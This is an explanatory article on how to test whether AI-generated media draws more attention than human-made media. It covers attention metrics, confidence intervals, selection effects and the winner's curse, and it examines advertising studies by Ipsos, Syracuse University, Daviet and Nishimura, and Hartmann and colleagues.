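# Measuring whether AI-generated media captures more attention than human-made media

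## The claim and the terms needed to test it

AI-generated media is text, images, music and video that an AI system produces from a written request, usually in seconds and at almost no cost. It spread quickly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and it now appears in social feeds, news sites, music catalogues, bookshops and advertising. Researchers, platforms and advertisers have since tried to measure whether it captures more attention than human-made media, but their results conflict.

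*AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (Wu, Ng and colleagues, 2026) found that an author's posts on LinkedIn, the professional social network, got more reactions and comments when the posts scored higher on an AI detector, software that estimates from a text alone how much of it AI wrote. *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (Deezer, 2026) reports that fully AI-generated tracks made up 44% of daily uploads to Deezer, a French music streaming service, in April 2026 but only 1% to 3% of plays. Someone who read only one of these findings would conclude either that audiences reward AI work or that they mostly ignore it, depending on which one they read.

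Neither finding concerns a single AI model. Wu and colleagues scored posts from June 2025 to February 2026 without knowing which writing tools the posters had used, and Deezer counts music from any generator its software can recognise, chiefly Suno and Udio.

### Three claims

"AI media captures more attention" can mean at least three things. The item claim is that an AI-generated item gets more attention than a human-made item when both are shown to the same people. For example, an AI advertisement might get more clicks, or an AI song might keep more listeners to the end. The producer claim is that a person who uses AI gets a larger audience than they would have without it. The market claim is that AI-generated work takes a growing share of all the time people spend reading, watching and listening.

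The LinkedIn result is about items and producers, and the Deezer figures are about the market, so both can be right. *AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem* (Weedon, François and Ponak, 2026) reports on a March 2026 meeting at Columbia University about "slop", the usual insult for cheap, mass-produced AI content. It makes a similar distinction between single pieces of content, the accounts that post them, and the whole system that distributes and pays for them, and adds that a researcher's choice among these levels can change the conclusion.

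An invented video app shows how the item claim can hold while the market claim fails. When the app's engineers test AI clips and human clips on the same audience, people watch the AI clips for 12 seconds on average and the human clips for 10. In January, 5% of the million clips the app shows each day are AI clips. By June, many users have switched on a filter that hides AI clips, and the figure is 2%. AI clips still hold people 20% longer on average, but their share of watching time has more than halved. The table adds a second app where the reverse happens. Its AI clips hold attention less well than human clips, but they are cheap, so the owner fills 40% of the feed with them.

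| Case | AI share of clips shown | Seconds per AI clip | Seconds per human clip | AI share of watching time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First app, January | 5% | 12 | 10 | 5.9% |
| First app, June | 2% | 12 | 10 | 2.4% |
| Second app | 40% | 8 | 10 | 34.8% |

The arithmetic is short. Let *s* be AI's share of the clips shown, and *r* the average time on an AI clip divided by the average time on a human clip. AI's share of total time is then

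*sr* / (*sr* + 1 − *s*).

With *s* at 2%, an AI clip would have to hold people 49 times as long as a human clip before AI took half of the total. When *r* is near 1, AI's share of the total depends mostly on exposure. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) attributes the low share of plays for AI tracks to the company's policy of keeping the AI tracks it detects out of automatic recommendations and editorial playlists. The policy may be only part of the reason, since listeners might have passed over many of those tracks anyway.

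AI media that succeeds in a mixed feed also may not succeed in an all-AI feed. OpenAI's Sora app, which offered only AI video, peaked at around a million users and fell below 500,000 before the company announced its closure in March 2026. Weedon and colleagues contrast this with the apparent success of AI clips in feeds that also carry human work. The closure is weak evidence about demand, because it is a single case and the app was also spending roughly $1 million a day.

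The producer claim can be true when the other two are false. Suppose a creator posts four clips a week and each gets 1,000 views. With AI she posts ten, and each gets 600. Her clips do worse individually, but her weekly total rises from 4,000 views to 6,000. If every creator on the app does the same, the gains largely cancel, because viewers have no more hours than before.

Success stories are poor evidence for the producer claim. In December 2025 a 17-year-old in Burkina Faso, working on a phone with OpenAI's Sora 2 video model, made a fake news report of a coup in France. It drew over 12 million views on Facebook, and his page passed 279,000 followers. Weedon and colleagues also report that he had first tried motivational videos, which failed, and then videos of a man turning into a snake, a rain of whales, and lions loose in Paris. Most people heard only about the coup video. A selection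 effect is a gap that arises from which items or people entered the comparison, not from who made the work. Any comparison between the AI work people have heard of and ordinary human work will contain one.

### What a test counts

An impression is one showing of an item to one person. The click-through rate, or CTR, is clicks divided by impressions, so 120 clicks from 10,000 impressions make a CTR of 1.2%. Engagement is a looser term for the recorded responses to an item, such as clicks, reactions, comments, shares and time spent. Researchers use whichever of these they can get data on. Wu and colleagues counted reactions and comments but had no data on shares, so "more engagement" in their work means something different than it does in a study of clicks or minutes watched.

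Raw counts mislead when items had different exposure. A post with 900 reactions that was shown to 100,000 people has three times as many reactions as a post with 300 that was shown to 10,000, but less than a third as many per impression. Exposure differs because of the recommender, the algorithm that decides who sees which item on a platform. Recommenders commonly favour items that they predict will draw engagement, so an early lead brings more impressions, which bring more engagement. Dividing by impressions corrects for how many people saw an item but not for which people. A post shown mainly to its author's keenest followers will have a higher rate than it would among strangers.

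A randomised test, or A/B test, avoids this problem. Chance decides which version each person sees, so the two groups are alike on average in age, taste and even traits nobody recorded. If their responses then differ by more than chance would explain, the version caused the difference. Wu and colleagues' study was not randomised. LinkedIn authors chose when to use AI and may have used it most on the posts they most wanted to succeed, which is why the researchers describe their result as a correlation.

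Chance still leaves noise, and a confidence interval measures how much. Suppose 10,000 people see an AI advertisement and 120 of them click, while another 10,000 see a human one and 100 click. The CTRs are 1.2% and 1.0%, and a press release could fairly call that a 20% win for AI. But a second run of the same test would give somewhat different numbers. A 95% confidence interval is a range that the analyst computes from the data by a method that, over many repetitions of the test, captures the true value about 95% of the time. For the difference between two rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, from groups of *n*₁ and *n*₂ people, the usual approximation is

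(*p*₁ − *p*₂) ± 1.96 × √( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂ ).

In the example, the difference is 0.2 percentage points, give or take 0.29, so the interval runs from about −0.09 to +0.49. Because the interval includes zero, the two advertisements may do equally well, or the human one may be slightly better. With 100,000 people in each group and the same two rates, the interval shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.29. All of it is above zero, so the AI advertisement does better.

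The AI advertisement outperformed only one other advertisement, which is weak evidence about AI advertisements in general. The formula also assumes that each person is counted only once. When the same people see an advertisement repeatedly, their responses are not independent, and the correct interval is wider than the one the formula gives.

### AI-generated and AI-assisted work

AI-generated work is work that an AI system made from a prompt (a written request), with at most light human editing. AI-assisted work is work that a person made using AI for part of the job, such as fixing an article's grammar or mastering a track.

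Audiences care whether AI creates a whole track or helps an artist make one. Deezer (2026) and the polling firm Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people in eight countries. Of these, 54% thought it unacceptable for a favourite artist to use AI to create a full track with little human involvement, while 45% thought it acceptable for that artist to produce, mix or master with AI.

Institutions define "AI-generated" differently. The *Content Guidelines* of KDP, Amazon's self-publishing service, count text as AI-generated if an AI tool wrote it, "even if you applied substantial edits afterwards". Under that rule, a novelist who rewrites half of a chatbot's draft has published an AI-generated book, though the book's status is less clear under the definition above. The European Union's label for fully AI-generated work is much narrower. According to the law firm Philip Lee, it is for work with no human-created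 elements and no human editorial control apart from the prompt.

The EU's drafters also had trouble with the boundary. Their first draft of a labelling code, in December 2025, asked companies to sort deepfakes (realistic fakes of real people or events) and published AI text into "fully AI-generated" and "AI-assisted". The final code of June 2026 dropped the sorting, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), though the code's optional icons still include one for fully generated work and one for modified work.

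Much of the work that involves AI, probably most of it, now falls between the two definitions. For example, a person might prompt a model, pick one of ten results, rewrite the opening and keep the rest. The counts are rough, and not all of them show a majority. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), a detector flagged 17,059 articles and classed 42.7% of them as a mixture of human and AI writing and the other 57.3% as AI-generated. Wu and colleagues' detector put about 61.5% of recent LinkedIn posts in the two classes between "human-written" and "AI-generated", but it also put about 51.5% of posts from before ChatGPT there, so a good part of that middle range reflects the detector's uncertainty rather than people and AI writing together.

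A figure for "AI" work is hard to interpret without knowing which kinds it covers. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that about 24% of the web pages that crawlers can reach contained AI text in August 2026, counting AI-generated and AI-edited text together. Wu and colleagues likewise put generated and edited posts on a single scale from 0 to 1. Deezer counts only fully generated tracks, and its software does not typically tag assisted ones. An unknown share of the other 97% or more of plays on Deezer therefore goes to songs made partly with AI. If Deezer had counted as broadly as the LinkedIn researchers did, the two findings might have looked closer together.

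### Who wants the answer

Attention is scarce because people's hours do not grow with the supply of media. Deezer's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026) reports nearly 90,000 AI track uploads a day. At three minutes a track, one person would need about 187 days of nonstop listening to hear a single day's uploads. The cost of production used to limit supply. Weedon and colleagues describe that cost as now close to zero, which leaves everyone competing for the audience's time.

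Advertisers mostly care about the item claim. At the same price per thousand impressions, an ad with a CTR of 1.2% brings in a fifth more visits than one with a CTR of 1.0%, whoever made the picture. Platforms earn money from the total time people spend on them, so they need to know whether AI work adds to that time or drives people away. Creators who use AI want the producer claim to be true, and those who don't want to know how much of their audience they are losing to AI work. The French Whisperer, a long-running history channel, lost roughly 60% of its views over a year and blames AI videos. That may be right, but a channel's views can fall for other reasons.

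The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) explains that, since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required clear labels on deepfakes and on AI text about matters of public interest. These labels may themselves change what people click on. Text that a human editor has reviewed and taken responsibility for is exempt, so the labelling requirement also depends on how much of the work a person did.

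The question is hardest for forecasters. They want to know whether media from better models will hold people's attention longer per item, take up a larger share of the feed, or both, but every measurement they can use comes from an existing model, often one its maker has since replaced.

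## Choosing a measure of attention

Anyone testing one of the three claims must choose a measure of attention, and the choice can decide the result. IAB, the US trade association for online advertising, and MRC, which audits the industry's audience figures, list dozens of measures in their *Attention Measurement Guidelines* (2025). They recommend no single method and warn that different methods may lead to different conclusions.

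### Noticing

The advertising industry's basic measure is viewability. An online ad is viewable if at least half its pixels stay on screen for one continuous second, or two seconds for a video ad. A viewable ad may go unseen, so IAB and MRC reserve "attention" for whether a person saw or heard the ad and how deeply they engaged with it.

Eye tracking gets closer to that. A camera follows a person's gaze, and software works out which part of the screen they looked at and for how long. The results are easy to misinterpret, because people also look for a long time at things that confuse them. If a woman in an AI video has six fingers on one hand, viewers may stare at the hand, which raises the video's score. Simulated feeds and automatic scrolling can also bias laboratory results.

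Eye tracking needs equipment, calibration and volunteers, so samples are often small. *AI video ads prompted emotional reactions in a small laboratory study* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes an experiment with 20 students that combined eye tracking with EEG, which records electrical activity at the scalp. The experiment compared AI and human-performed versions of an ad for an invented career service, and some viewers struggled to connect the story to the service in both versions. Nordqvist doesn't name the AI tool, and 20 students are too few to settle which kind of ad holds attention better.

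Measurement companies avoid the expense of eye tracking by using models that predict gaze from ordinary viewing logs. Mike Follett, who runs the eye-tracking firm Lumen Research, told Google's marketing site, Think with Google, that Lumen's standard model uses factors such as format, placement and viewability but not creative design. Such a model would give the same score to an AI-generated ad and a human-made ad in the same slot, however people reacted to them.

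The other way to measure noticing is to ask people afterwards which ads they remember. Recall of an ad depends on the other ads shown with it. Across the three experiments in *The power of creative advertising*, 240 students saw the same six ordinary ads, either with six other ordinary ads or with six award-winning ones. They remembered the same six ads less well when the others were award-winning. Researchers can therefore raise or lower an AI ad's recall score by choosing which ads to show with it.

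Recall tests cost more than log data but less than most laboratory work. Ipsos' *Creative|Spark*, a commercial panel test that covers memory for an ad and its brand, starts at $5,900. A comparison needs at least two ads, and testing two cost Canadian clients about C$19,750 in 2023, according to Ipsos' *Creative|Spark* (2023).

### Clicks and watch time

Platforms record clicks automatically, at almost no cost. A click means that a person chose to open an item, usually because of its headline or preview picture. The easiest way to raise the click-through rate (CTR) is to improve the preview without changing the item. With AI, a creator can cheaply generate fifty preview pictures and keep the one that draws the most clicks. Accidental taps and bots also inflate the count, though IAB and MRC require measurement companies to filter out bots.

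Clicks also depend on who is looking. In *The Ranking Effect* (2025), people chose posts from a feed of Reddit posts. The odds that a person chose a post were about 40% higher if they had listed its topic as an interest, and about 110% higher if it came from a forum they said they browsed. INFORMS's *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* (2026) reports that AI ads outperformed human ones on clicks in a live campaign, but a click doesn't show whether the person stayed.

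Total watch time combines how often people open a clip with how long they watch it, so it can rank clips differently from open rate or the share of a clip that people watch. Suppose a platform shows two clips 1,000 times each. People open clip A, which is 10 seconds long, in 5% of showings and watch it for 8 seconds on average. They open clip B, which is a minute long, in 3% of showings and watch it for 20 seconds on average. Clip A has the higher open rate, and its viewers watch more of it on average (80% versus 33%), but clip B has more total watch time (600 seconds versus 400).

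| Measure | Clip A | Clip B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens per 1,000 showings | 50 | 30 | A |
| Seconds per open | 8 | 20 | B |
| Seconds per 1,000 showings | 400 | 600 | B |
| Average share of the clip watched | 80% | 33% | A |

A gets two-thirds more clicks, but B gets 50% more total viewing time. If people watched B for less than 13.3 seconds on average, A would get more total viewing time too. If A came from an AI system, the system's maker could accurately advertise the first or last row, and a rival could accurately advertise the middle two.

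The last row is a form of completion, which measures how much of an item people finish. Creators can raise it by making shorter clips. Watch time favors longer clips, because a ten-second clip can't hold a viewer for twenty seconds unless they replay it. It also counts autoplayed videos, unskippable ads, and phones left playing unattended. Platforms record watch time automatically, and creators can usually see it for their own work. Outside researchers need the platform's help or volunteers who agree to install tracking software.

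### Reactions, return visits, absorption and total time

Reactions and comments are public on most platforms, so outsiders can easily count them, but few people leave them. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) tracked users of X for a day. They logged 31,536 views by 1,023 people, but only 961 usable likes, reposts and replies, or about three per hundred views. These came from 149 of the participants.

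The counts also rise with exposure. *Too Good to Be Real* (2026), a study of votes on written answers, deals with this by ranking the answers to each question by votes and sorting them into four levels, so a popular question doesn't make all its answers look good. Ranking can't correct for hostile comments. Forty comments under an AI video may all be complaints that it is AI, and some creators plant mistakes to provoke corrections.

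Return visits are a measure of whether people come back to an account or an app days or weeks later. A misleading preview picture helps less here, because people who feel cheated have less reason to return. But habit and phone notifications also bring people back. The measure is slow because researchers have to follow the same people for weeks. It also suits accounts and whole services better than single items, because a person who saw 300 clips on Monday and opened the app on Tuesday probably didn't come back for any one of them.

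Reading time can be a poor measure of attention to stories, because a slow reader and a gripped reader may both take an hour. Researchers instead ask people how absorbed they were in the story, a state that psychologists call narrative transportation. Readers rate statements about things such as how vividly they pictured the events or how often their minds wandered. These ratings can capture a depth of attention that logged reading times don't, but they rely on readers' memory and honesty, and they may shift when readers learn that AI wrote a story. Researchers also usually pay people to finish, when some would otherwise have stopped early. Paying for reading time gets expensive, which favours short texts.

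Total time on a service is the broadest measure. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* points out that it is of little use for choosing what to show next, so recommenders work from more immediate signals such as predicted clicks. To find out whether AI clips add to total time, a platform would have to hide them from a random group of users for some weeks and compare that group's minutes per day with other users'. Outsiders can't run that test. It could also show no difference even if people watch each AI clip for longer, since the 600 seconds they spent on clip B might otherwise have gone to a clip C.

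### Ten pairs of advertisements

The best-known recent comparison of AI and human advertising, Ipsos' *AI Ads Are Good Enough — And That's the Problem*, relies mainly on what a panel remembered, chose and said. Ipsos carried out the study with Adam Peruta and Carrie Riby, professors at Syracuse University, which announced the results in May 2026. Peruta took ten existing 30-second ads for brands including Cheerios, Chewy, Fiat and Visa. Google's Gemini inferred the creative brief behind each one, the document that tells an ad team the goal, audience, message and tone. Gemini then wrote a new concept and shot list from the brief, and OpenAI's Sora 2, released in autumn 2025, turned the list into an ad. Nobody edited the output, though the team regenerated ads with distorted bodies or odd movements until each was good enough to test.

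Syracuse University's *Newhouse Research Finds AI Ads Fall Short on Sales Impact* (2026) says the human ads were made before 2021, to ensure that no AI tools were used. That can't be true of all ten, because one is for Ray-Ban Meta smart glasses, which went on sale in 2023. Ipsos describes the human ads more loosely, as having "limited-to-no" use of generative AI.

The 3,000 US respondents saw the ads through Creative|Spark. Few could pick out the AI ads, but the two partners, Ipsos and Syracuse University, publish different figures. Ipsos reports that 25% of people who saw an AI ad were at least somewhat confident that AI had made it. Syracuse University reports 13%, and says 13% of people who saw a human ad also suspected AI. Both report that 40% of all viewers were unsure either way. The share for human ads matters most, because if people suspect human ads as often as AI ads, they can't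 tell them apart, whether the detection figure is 25% or 13%.

The viewers' ratings favoured the human ads by small margins.

| Viewers who said the ad is | Human ads | AI ads | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye-catching | 56% | 52% | 4 |
| Imaginative | 49% | 46% | 3 |
| Entertaining | 55% | 48% | 7 |
| Unique | 52% | 47% | 5 |
| One people will talk about | 40% | 37% | 3 |

If 1,500 people rated each kind, the 95% confidence interval for the seven-point gap runs from about 3 to 11 points. The interval for each of the two three-point gaps runs from just below zero to about 6.5 points, so those gaps could be due to chance.

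"Eye-catching" is the closest thing to an attention result that Ipsos published for these ads. Creative|Spark produces a Brand Attention score, which measures whether people remember the ad and name the right brand, but the study doesn't report it separately. It reports the Creative Effect Index, Ipsos's forecast of short-term sales, which multiplies Brand Attention by a measure of how much the ad changes people's choice of brand. The published numbers therefore don't show whether the human ads won because people remembered them better or because they were more persuasive.

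An earlier Ipsos study, *Misfits and the Machine* (2025), did report attention. It tested ten ads from major brands with 1,500 respondents and classified each ad as led by people or by AI. In Ipsos' later presentation of the results, the human-led ads scored higher on the Brand Attention Index. The ads were for different brands, however, which may explain some of the difference.

The emotional results depend heavily on the question asked. On the ratings that Ipsos groups as "Empathy and Fitting In", such as whether an ad is believable and made for people like the viewer, human ads scored 55% and AI ads 54%. But when Ipsos asked people to compare AI and non-AI advertising directly, 46% said that ads made without AI are more emotionally engaging, and only 18% chose ads made with it. The second question seems to measure AI's reputation more than responses to these ads, since few viewers knew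 which ones AI had made. The AI ads still had weak spots, such as the Fiat ad. Gemini's brief for it asked for defiant energy and subtle humour, but it was among the least emotionally stirring ads in the set.

Ipsos found the human ads 14% stronger on predicted short-term sales and 17% stronger on its index of long-term brand health. Syracuse University reports that the human ads scored 11 points above Ipsos's short-term benchmark and the AI ads 5 points below it. If the benchmark is 100, the AI average of 95 is 14% below the human average of 111, and the human average is 17% above the AI one. Consistent with this, *Human-Made Ads Still Perform Better Than AI Spots, Study Finds* (Greenwood, 2026) describes the AI ads as 14% weaker. These results are forecasts, and although Ipsos has checked its index against models of actual sales more than 1,000 times, it did not measure sales for these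 ads.

Ten pairs are also a small sample of ads, however many people watch them. The human-made Chewy holiday ad was the most effective of the twenty, and one ad like that can change an average substantially. If both ads in nine pairs scored 100, and the tenth pair's human ad scored 150 to the AI ad's 100, the human average would be 5% higher. The AI versions for Febreze and Herbal Essences, which presented a simple problem and solution, did well. Both Cheerios ads scored near the top of Ipsos's database, which the researchers credit to an unusually good brief.

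Creative|Spark places each ad among other content to imitate distraction, which is better than showing it alone. But the respondents had agreed to take part in a study and had to watch the ads, whereas most people scrolling a feed would pass both the AI and human-made versions within a second or two. Ipsos also sells ad testing, so it benefits from a finding that AI ads look fine but underperform. The numbers may still be right, but nobody without a stake in ad testing has repeated the study.

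### Engagement and approval

Panels mostly record what people say, which often differs from what platform logs show they do. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 Twitter users in February 2023: the first ten that the recommender would have shown them, and the ten most recent from accounts they followed. The users then said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one.

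The recommender's picks did only slightly better overall, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the ratings vary), and its political picks did worse, by 0.18. Yet in Twitter's own randomised tests, the recommender's feed had kept people on the platform longer than the chronological one.

Widely shared content is often not widely liked, which Steve Rathje and Jay Van Bavel call the paradox of virality. In *The Psychology of Virality*, they describe a survey of 511 Americans who thought that divisive and negative posts spread widely but should not. They suggest that people may stare at an upsetting post as they would at a car crash, or share things to win approval from their own side. A tiny minority may also do most of the sharing. By one estimate, about 0.1% of Twitter users share about 80% of the misinformation there.

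Economists often answer that behaviour is better evidence of what people want, because people can state a preference without acting on it. If people say they want serious news but click on gossip, perhaps they want gossip. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) found such a gap among young adults, who said they preferred high-quality sources but engaged with them no more than with others. Rathje and Van Bavel reply with the example of smokers, 70% of whom say they would like to quit. Smokers buy cigarettes because they are addicted, so their purchases are poor evidence that they want to be smokers.

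Kinds of engagement also differ in how closely they match users' values. Epstein and colleagues compared X users' stated values with the values in the posts they engaged with. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, Democrats' reposts scored 0.41, their likes 0.25 and their replies −0.07, so on average they replied to posts that conflicted slightly with their values. The pattern was similar but weaker for Republicans. X's recommender nonetheless gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like.

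Dividing likes by reposts is a simple way to correct raw counts. Rathje and Van Bavel report that hostile tweets got more likes than others but fewer likes per retweet, and that a low ratio went with disapproval from human judges. Suppose an AI video has 1,000 likes and 500 reposts, and a human-made one has 600 likes and 100 reposts. The AI video leads on both counts but has only 2 likes per repost, compared with 6 for the human-made one, so it probably spread further than people's liking for it would explain.

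These studies show that a high response count can't establish whether people like the posts they respond to. None of them compared AI work with human work, so they don't show that people secretly dislike the AI posts they respond to. Surveys may be worthwhile even for a company that cares only about its numbers. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop where 18 experts from seven major platforms agreed that ranking posts partly by users' survey answers can improve retention, the share of users who keep coming back.

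### Matching the measure to the claim

A claim about attention should state its unit, and the measure should use the same unit. "This AI clip holds people longer than that human clip" is a claim about seconds per showing, so the test should count seconds per 1,000 showings. Counting seconds per open would leave out everyone who scrolled past. An advertiser who pays for visits should count clicks per 1,000 showings, and one who wants sales should count sales.

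The producer claim is about a person's whole output, so testing it requires the total audience per creator per month, plus return visits to show whether that audience lasts. Testing the market claim requires AI's share of all the time people spend, plus total time on the service to show whether AI work added hours or took them from something else. Testing a claim about what people prefer or enjoy requires asking them, because counts of clicks or minutes can't substitute for their answers.

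Researchers should also choose the measure before they see the results. Suppose AI and human work capture equal attention, and a team tests seven independent measures at the usual 95% confidence level. The chance that at least one shows a statistically significant gap is 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%.

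## Choosing which AI work and which human work to compare

After choosing a measure, a team has to decide which items will represent AI work and which will represent human work. Suppose an advertising agency has 200 AI images and 30 photographs from a freelancer. It could compare a random AI image with a random photograph, the art director's favourite from each set, or the favourite AI image with a photograph the client already owns. All three compare AI work with human work, but they could easily give different results.

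In the ten pairs of ads that Ipsos and Syracuse University tested, selection favoured the human side. The human ads were commercials that the brands had already approved and released, whereas the AI side had only one concept per brief. Agencies usually drop several ideas before a client approves one, so the amount of selection probably differed between the two sides, although Adam Peruta, who built the AI ads, told Syracuse University that the only thing that changed was who made them.

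### The best of many

Suppose a designer's ads have a mean CTR of 0.65% and a standard deviation of 0.31 points, so that about two-thirds of them fall between 0.34% and 0.96%. If the rates follow a bell curve, the expected CTR of the best of *n* ads is

mean + *e* × standard deviation,

where *e* is how far, in standard deviations, the highest of *n* random draws lies above the mean on average. For 20 ads *e* is 1.87, so the expected best is 0.65 + 1.87 × 0.31 = 1.23%.

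| Ads to choose from | *e* | Expected CTR of the best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.65% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.82% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.01% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 1.23% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.43% |

A producer that makes more ads to choose from can therefore win without a better average. If an AI tool's images average 0.55%, with the same spread, the best of 20 should get about 1.13%. A designer with time for two ads should get 0.82% from the better one. The chosen AI image is then 37% better than the chosen human ad, even though the typical AI image is 15% worse than the typical human ad.

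This assumes that the agency can tell which ad is best, but it only has the rates it measured in a test. Suppose that 20 ads all have a true CTR of 0.65%, and the agency shows each one 670 times. A typical ad will get four or five clicks, but by chance some will get two and some eight. The standard deviation of the measured rates will be √(0.0065 × 0.9935 / 670), or 0.31 points, the same spread as before. The top ad's measured rate will again be around 1.23%. When the agency shows that ad to new people, its rate will fall to about 0.65%.

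Statisticians call this the winner's curse. The item at the top of a noisy ranking has probably had some luck, so its score overstates how good it is. Most real sets of ads mix luck with true differences, and the share of the winner's lead over the average that remains on a retest is roughly the share of the variance (the standard deviation squared) that comes from true differences. With 4,000 impressions per ad, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of 0.13 points. If the total standard deviation is 0.31 points, luck accounts for about 17% of the variance, and the winner's score would drop from 1.23% to about 1.13% on a retest. If luck made up half the variance, the score would drop to 0.94%.

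### A designer against a tuned system

The 0.65% and the 0.31 points come from a real designer's work, which did worse than an AI system's in a live Instagram campaign. Daviet and Nishimura built the system for an outdoor-activities company and reported the results in *Leveraging Generative AI to Create Visual Content in Digital Advertising* (*Marketing Science*, 2026). They needed background images that people would click on and that the company's managers would accept as right for the brand.

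Their system describes each landscape with 304 numbers, 48 for the layout (where the sky, trees, water and mountains go) and 256 for the style. It learned its layouts from 135,719 landscape pictures. Each set of 304 numbers corresponds to a picture, so looking for a good ad means looking for a good set of numbers.

Two neural networks guide the search. One predicts a picture's CTR from its 304 numbers, and the other predicts the chance that managers will find it acceptable. Both are Bayesian, which here means the system keeps 128 versions of each and gives more weight to those that fit the data so far. When the versions disagree about a kind of picture, the researchers need more data on it.

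The system uses that disagreement to plan each round of testing. It simulates the clicks that a candidate batch might get under each of the 128 versions, at 4,000 impressions per picture. It then calculates how much each simulated result would change its estimate of where the best pictures lie, and picks the batch with the largest expected change. The researchers run that batch as real ads. Before the next round, the system gives more weight to the versions that predicted the clicks well. Each round has its own baseline in the CTR network, so a busy booking week doesn't make that week's pictures look good.

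After nine rounds, very few of the pictures that the networks rated highest for clicks were also among those they rated highest for brand fit. A search for clicks alone would therefore have turned up many ads that the company couldn't use.

The journal's publisher, INFORMS, reports the mean and standard deviation for three sets of images. The last two columns of the table show the results of applying the best-of-many formula to these figures, assuming the spread comes entirely from true differences.

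| Source of the images | Mean CTR | Standard deviation | Expected best of 5 | Expected best of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI system tuned for clicks and brand fit | 0.98% | 0.26 | 1.28% | 1.47% |
| AI tuned only for looks | 0.78% | 0.41 | 1.26% | 1.55% |
| Professional designer | 0.65% | 0.31 | 1.01% | 1.23% |

Comparing means is fair in that it uses each side's whole batch rather than its best image. If scores follow a bell curve, a random image from the tuned system would beat a random image from the designer about 79% of the time. The tuned system also beat the AI tuned for looks by 0.20 points, more than the 0.13-point gap between that AI and the designer. An advertiser who made 20 images, tested them all and kept one might still do better with the AI tuned for looks, because its results vary more.

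The system had nine rounds of click data to learn from. If the designer worked without any, part of the gap comes from that feedback, and a designer who saw the same results might have narrowed it.

Eighteen months later, in an important booking season, the company ran the system's images again without retraining the system. Their rate was 3.38%, against 3.24% for the company's current human-designed campaign. INFORMS presents this as confirmation that what the system learned had lasted. But the lead had shrunk from 51% to 4%, and each side would have needed about 125,000 impressions for a 95% confidence interval on the difference to exclude zero. The two tests are also hard to compare, because the second used different human ads and both rates were several times higher than before.

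In Daviet and Nishimura's analysis, the AI system beat the designer's batch in 99.59% of samples. That figure accounts for chance variation in clicks but not for the choice of designer. Suppose that professional designers' average click-through rates for this company would centre on 0.85%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. About one designer in six would then do no better than this designer's 0.65%, and the system's lead over a typical designer would be 0.13 points instead of 0.33. More impressions would make the estimate for this designer more precise but would not show how other designers perform.

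The study shows that a system with this kind of tuning can beat a professional at least once. But it covers only landscape backgrounds for one company, made by a generator that draws only landscapes, and results may differ for ads that need faces, products or text. University of Hamburg's *New Paper in the Journal of Marketing* (2025) similarly reports that image AI that researchers had trained for goals such as attention or buying interest often outperformed traditional advertising. Neither result applies to someone who types a request into a general-purpose image tool and uses the first picture.

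### Which human-made image?

In *The power of generative marketing*, Hartmann, Exner and Domdey (2025) tested general-purpose AI tools and reported in the abstract an "up to 50% higher click-through rate than a human-made image". The human-made image was a $9 stock photo of two hands holding puzzle pieces in front of a sunset. A marketing expert with 25 years of experience had picked it to advertise online marketing courses.

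The study compared a stock photo with seven AI images, each from a different model released between October 2023 and February 2024. Software turned the photo into a text description, and each model generated an image from that description, so the idea behind every AI ad came from the human-made photo. The ads ran on Meta's platform from 27 February to 2 March 2024. Because Meta limits the number of ads in a test, the researchers ran two tests at the same time and included the stock photo in both.

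| Image | Test | Impressions | Clicks | CTR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 (OpenAI) | A | 16,579 | 133 | 0.80% |
| Midjourney v6 | A | 19,310 | 105 | 0.54% |
| Imagine (Meta) | A | 19,851 | 107 | 0.54% |
| Stock photo | A | 18,531 | 98 | 0.53% |
| Stock photo | B | 19,606 | 101 | 0.52% |
| Imagen 2 (Google) | B | 19,170 | 97 | 0.51% |
| Firefly 2 (Adobe) | B | 19,612 | 97 | 0.49% |
| Realistic Vision | B | 20,348 | 88 | 0.43% |
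| SDXL Turbo (Stability AI) | A | 20,015 | 81 | 0.40% |

Only the DALL-E 3 ad clearly beat the photo. Together, the seven AI ads got 708 clicks from 134,885 impressions, a click-through rate of 0.52%. The photo got 199 clicks from 38,137 impressions, also 0.52%.

The winner's curse doesn't explain the DALL-E 3 result. If all seven ads had the same true click rate, the luckiest would have measured about 0.60%, not 0.80%. The size of the lead is much less certain, because it is estimated from 133 clicks against 98, and the 95% interval for the lead runs from about 17% to 97%. The result also comes from only one DALL-E 3 picture. The researchers note that this picture shows the puzzle pieces from the viewer's own position, which may have made it easier for people to imagine themselves in the scene, while the photo shows another person. A second DALL-E 3 picture from the same description might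 have had a different viewpoint and done no better than the photo.

Technical University of Munich's *The Power of Generative AI in Visual Marketing* (2024), a public announcement of the study, gives the 50% figure but omits the results of the other six ads. It also claims that the AI images consistently scored higher than human ones on quality and realism, but in the largest part of the study, only one of the seven models beat the human images on realism.

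That part is a better guide to typical work, because the researchers drew 300 human images at random from each of eight collections, such as company and user photos. They generated AI counterparts, and when a model returned several pictures, they used the first instead of choosing the best. People rated the images on a seven-point scale. Four models scored higher than the human images on quality, but by at most 0.16 points. DALL-E 3, which won the ad test, scored slightly below the human images on quality and about half a point below them on realism.

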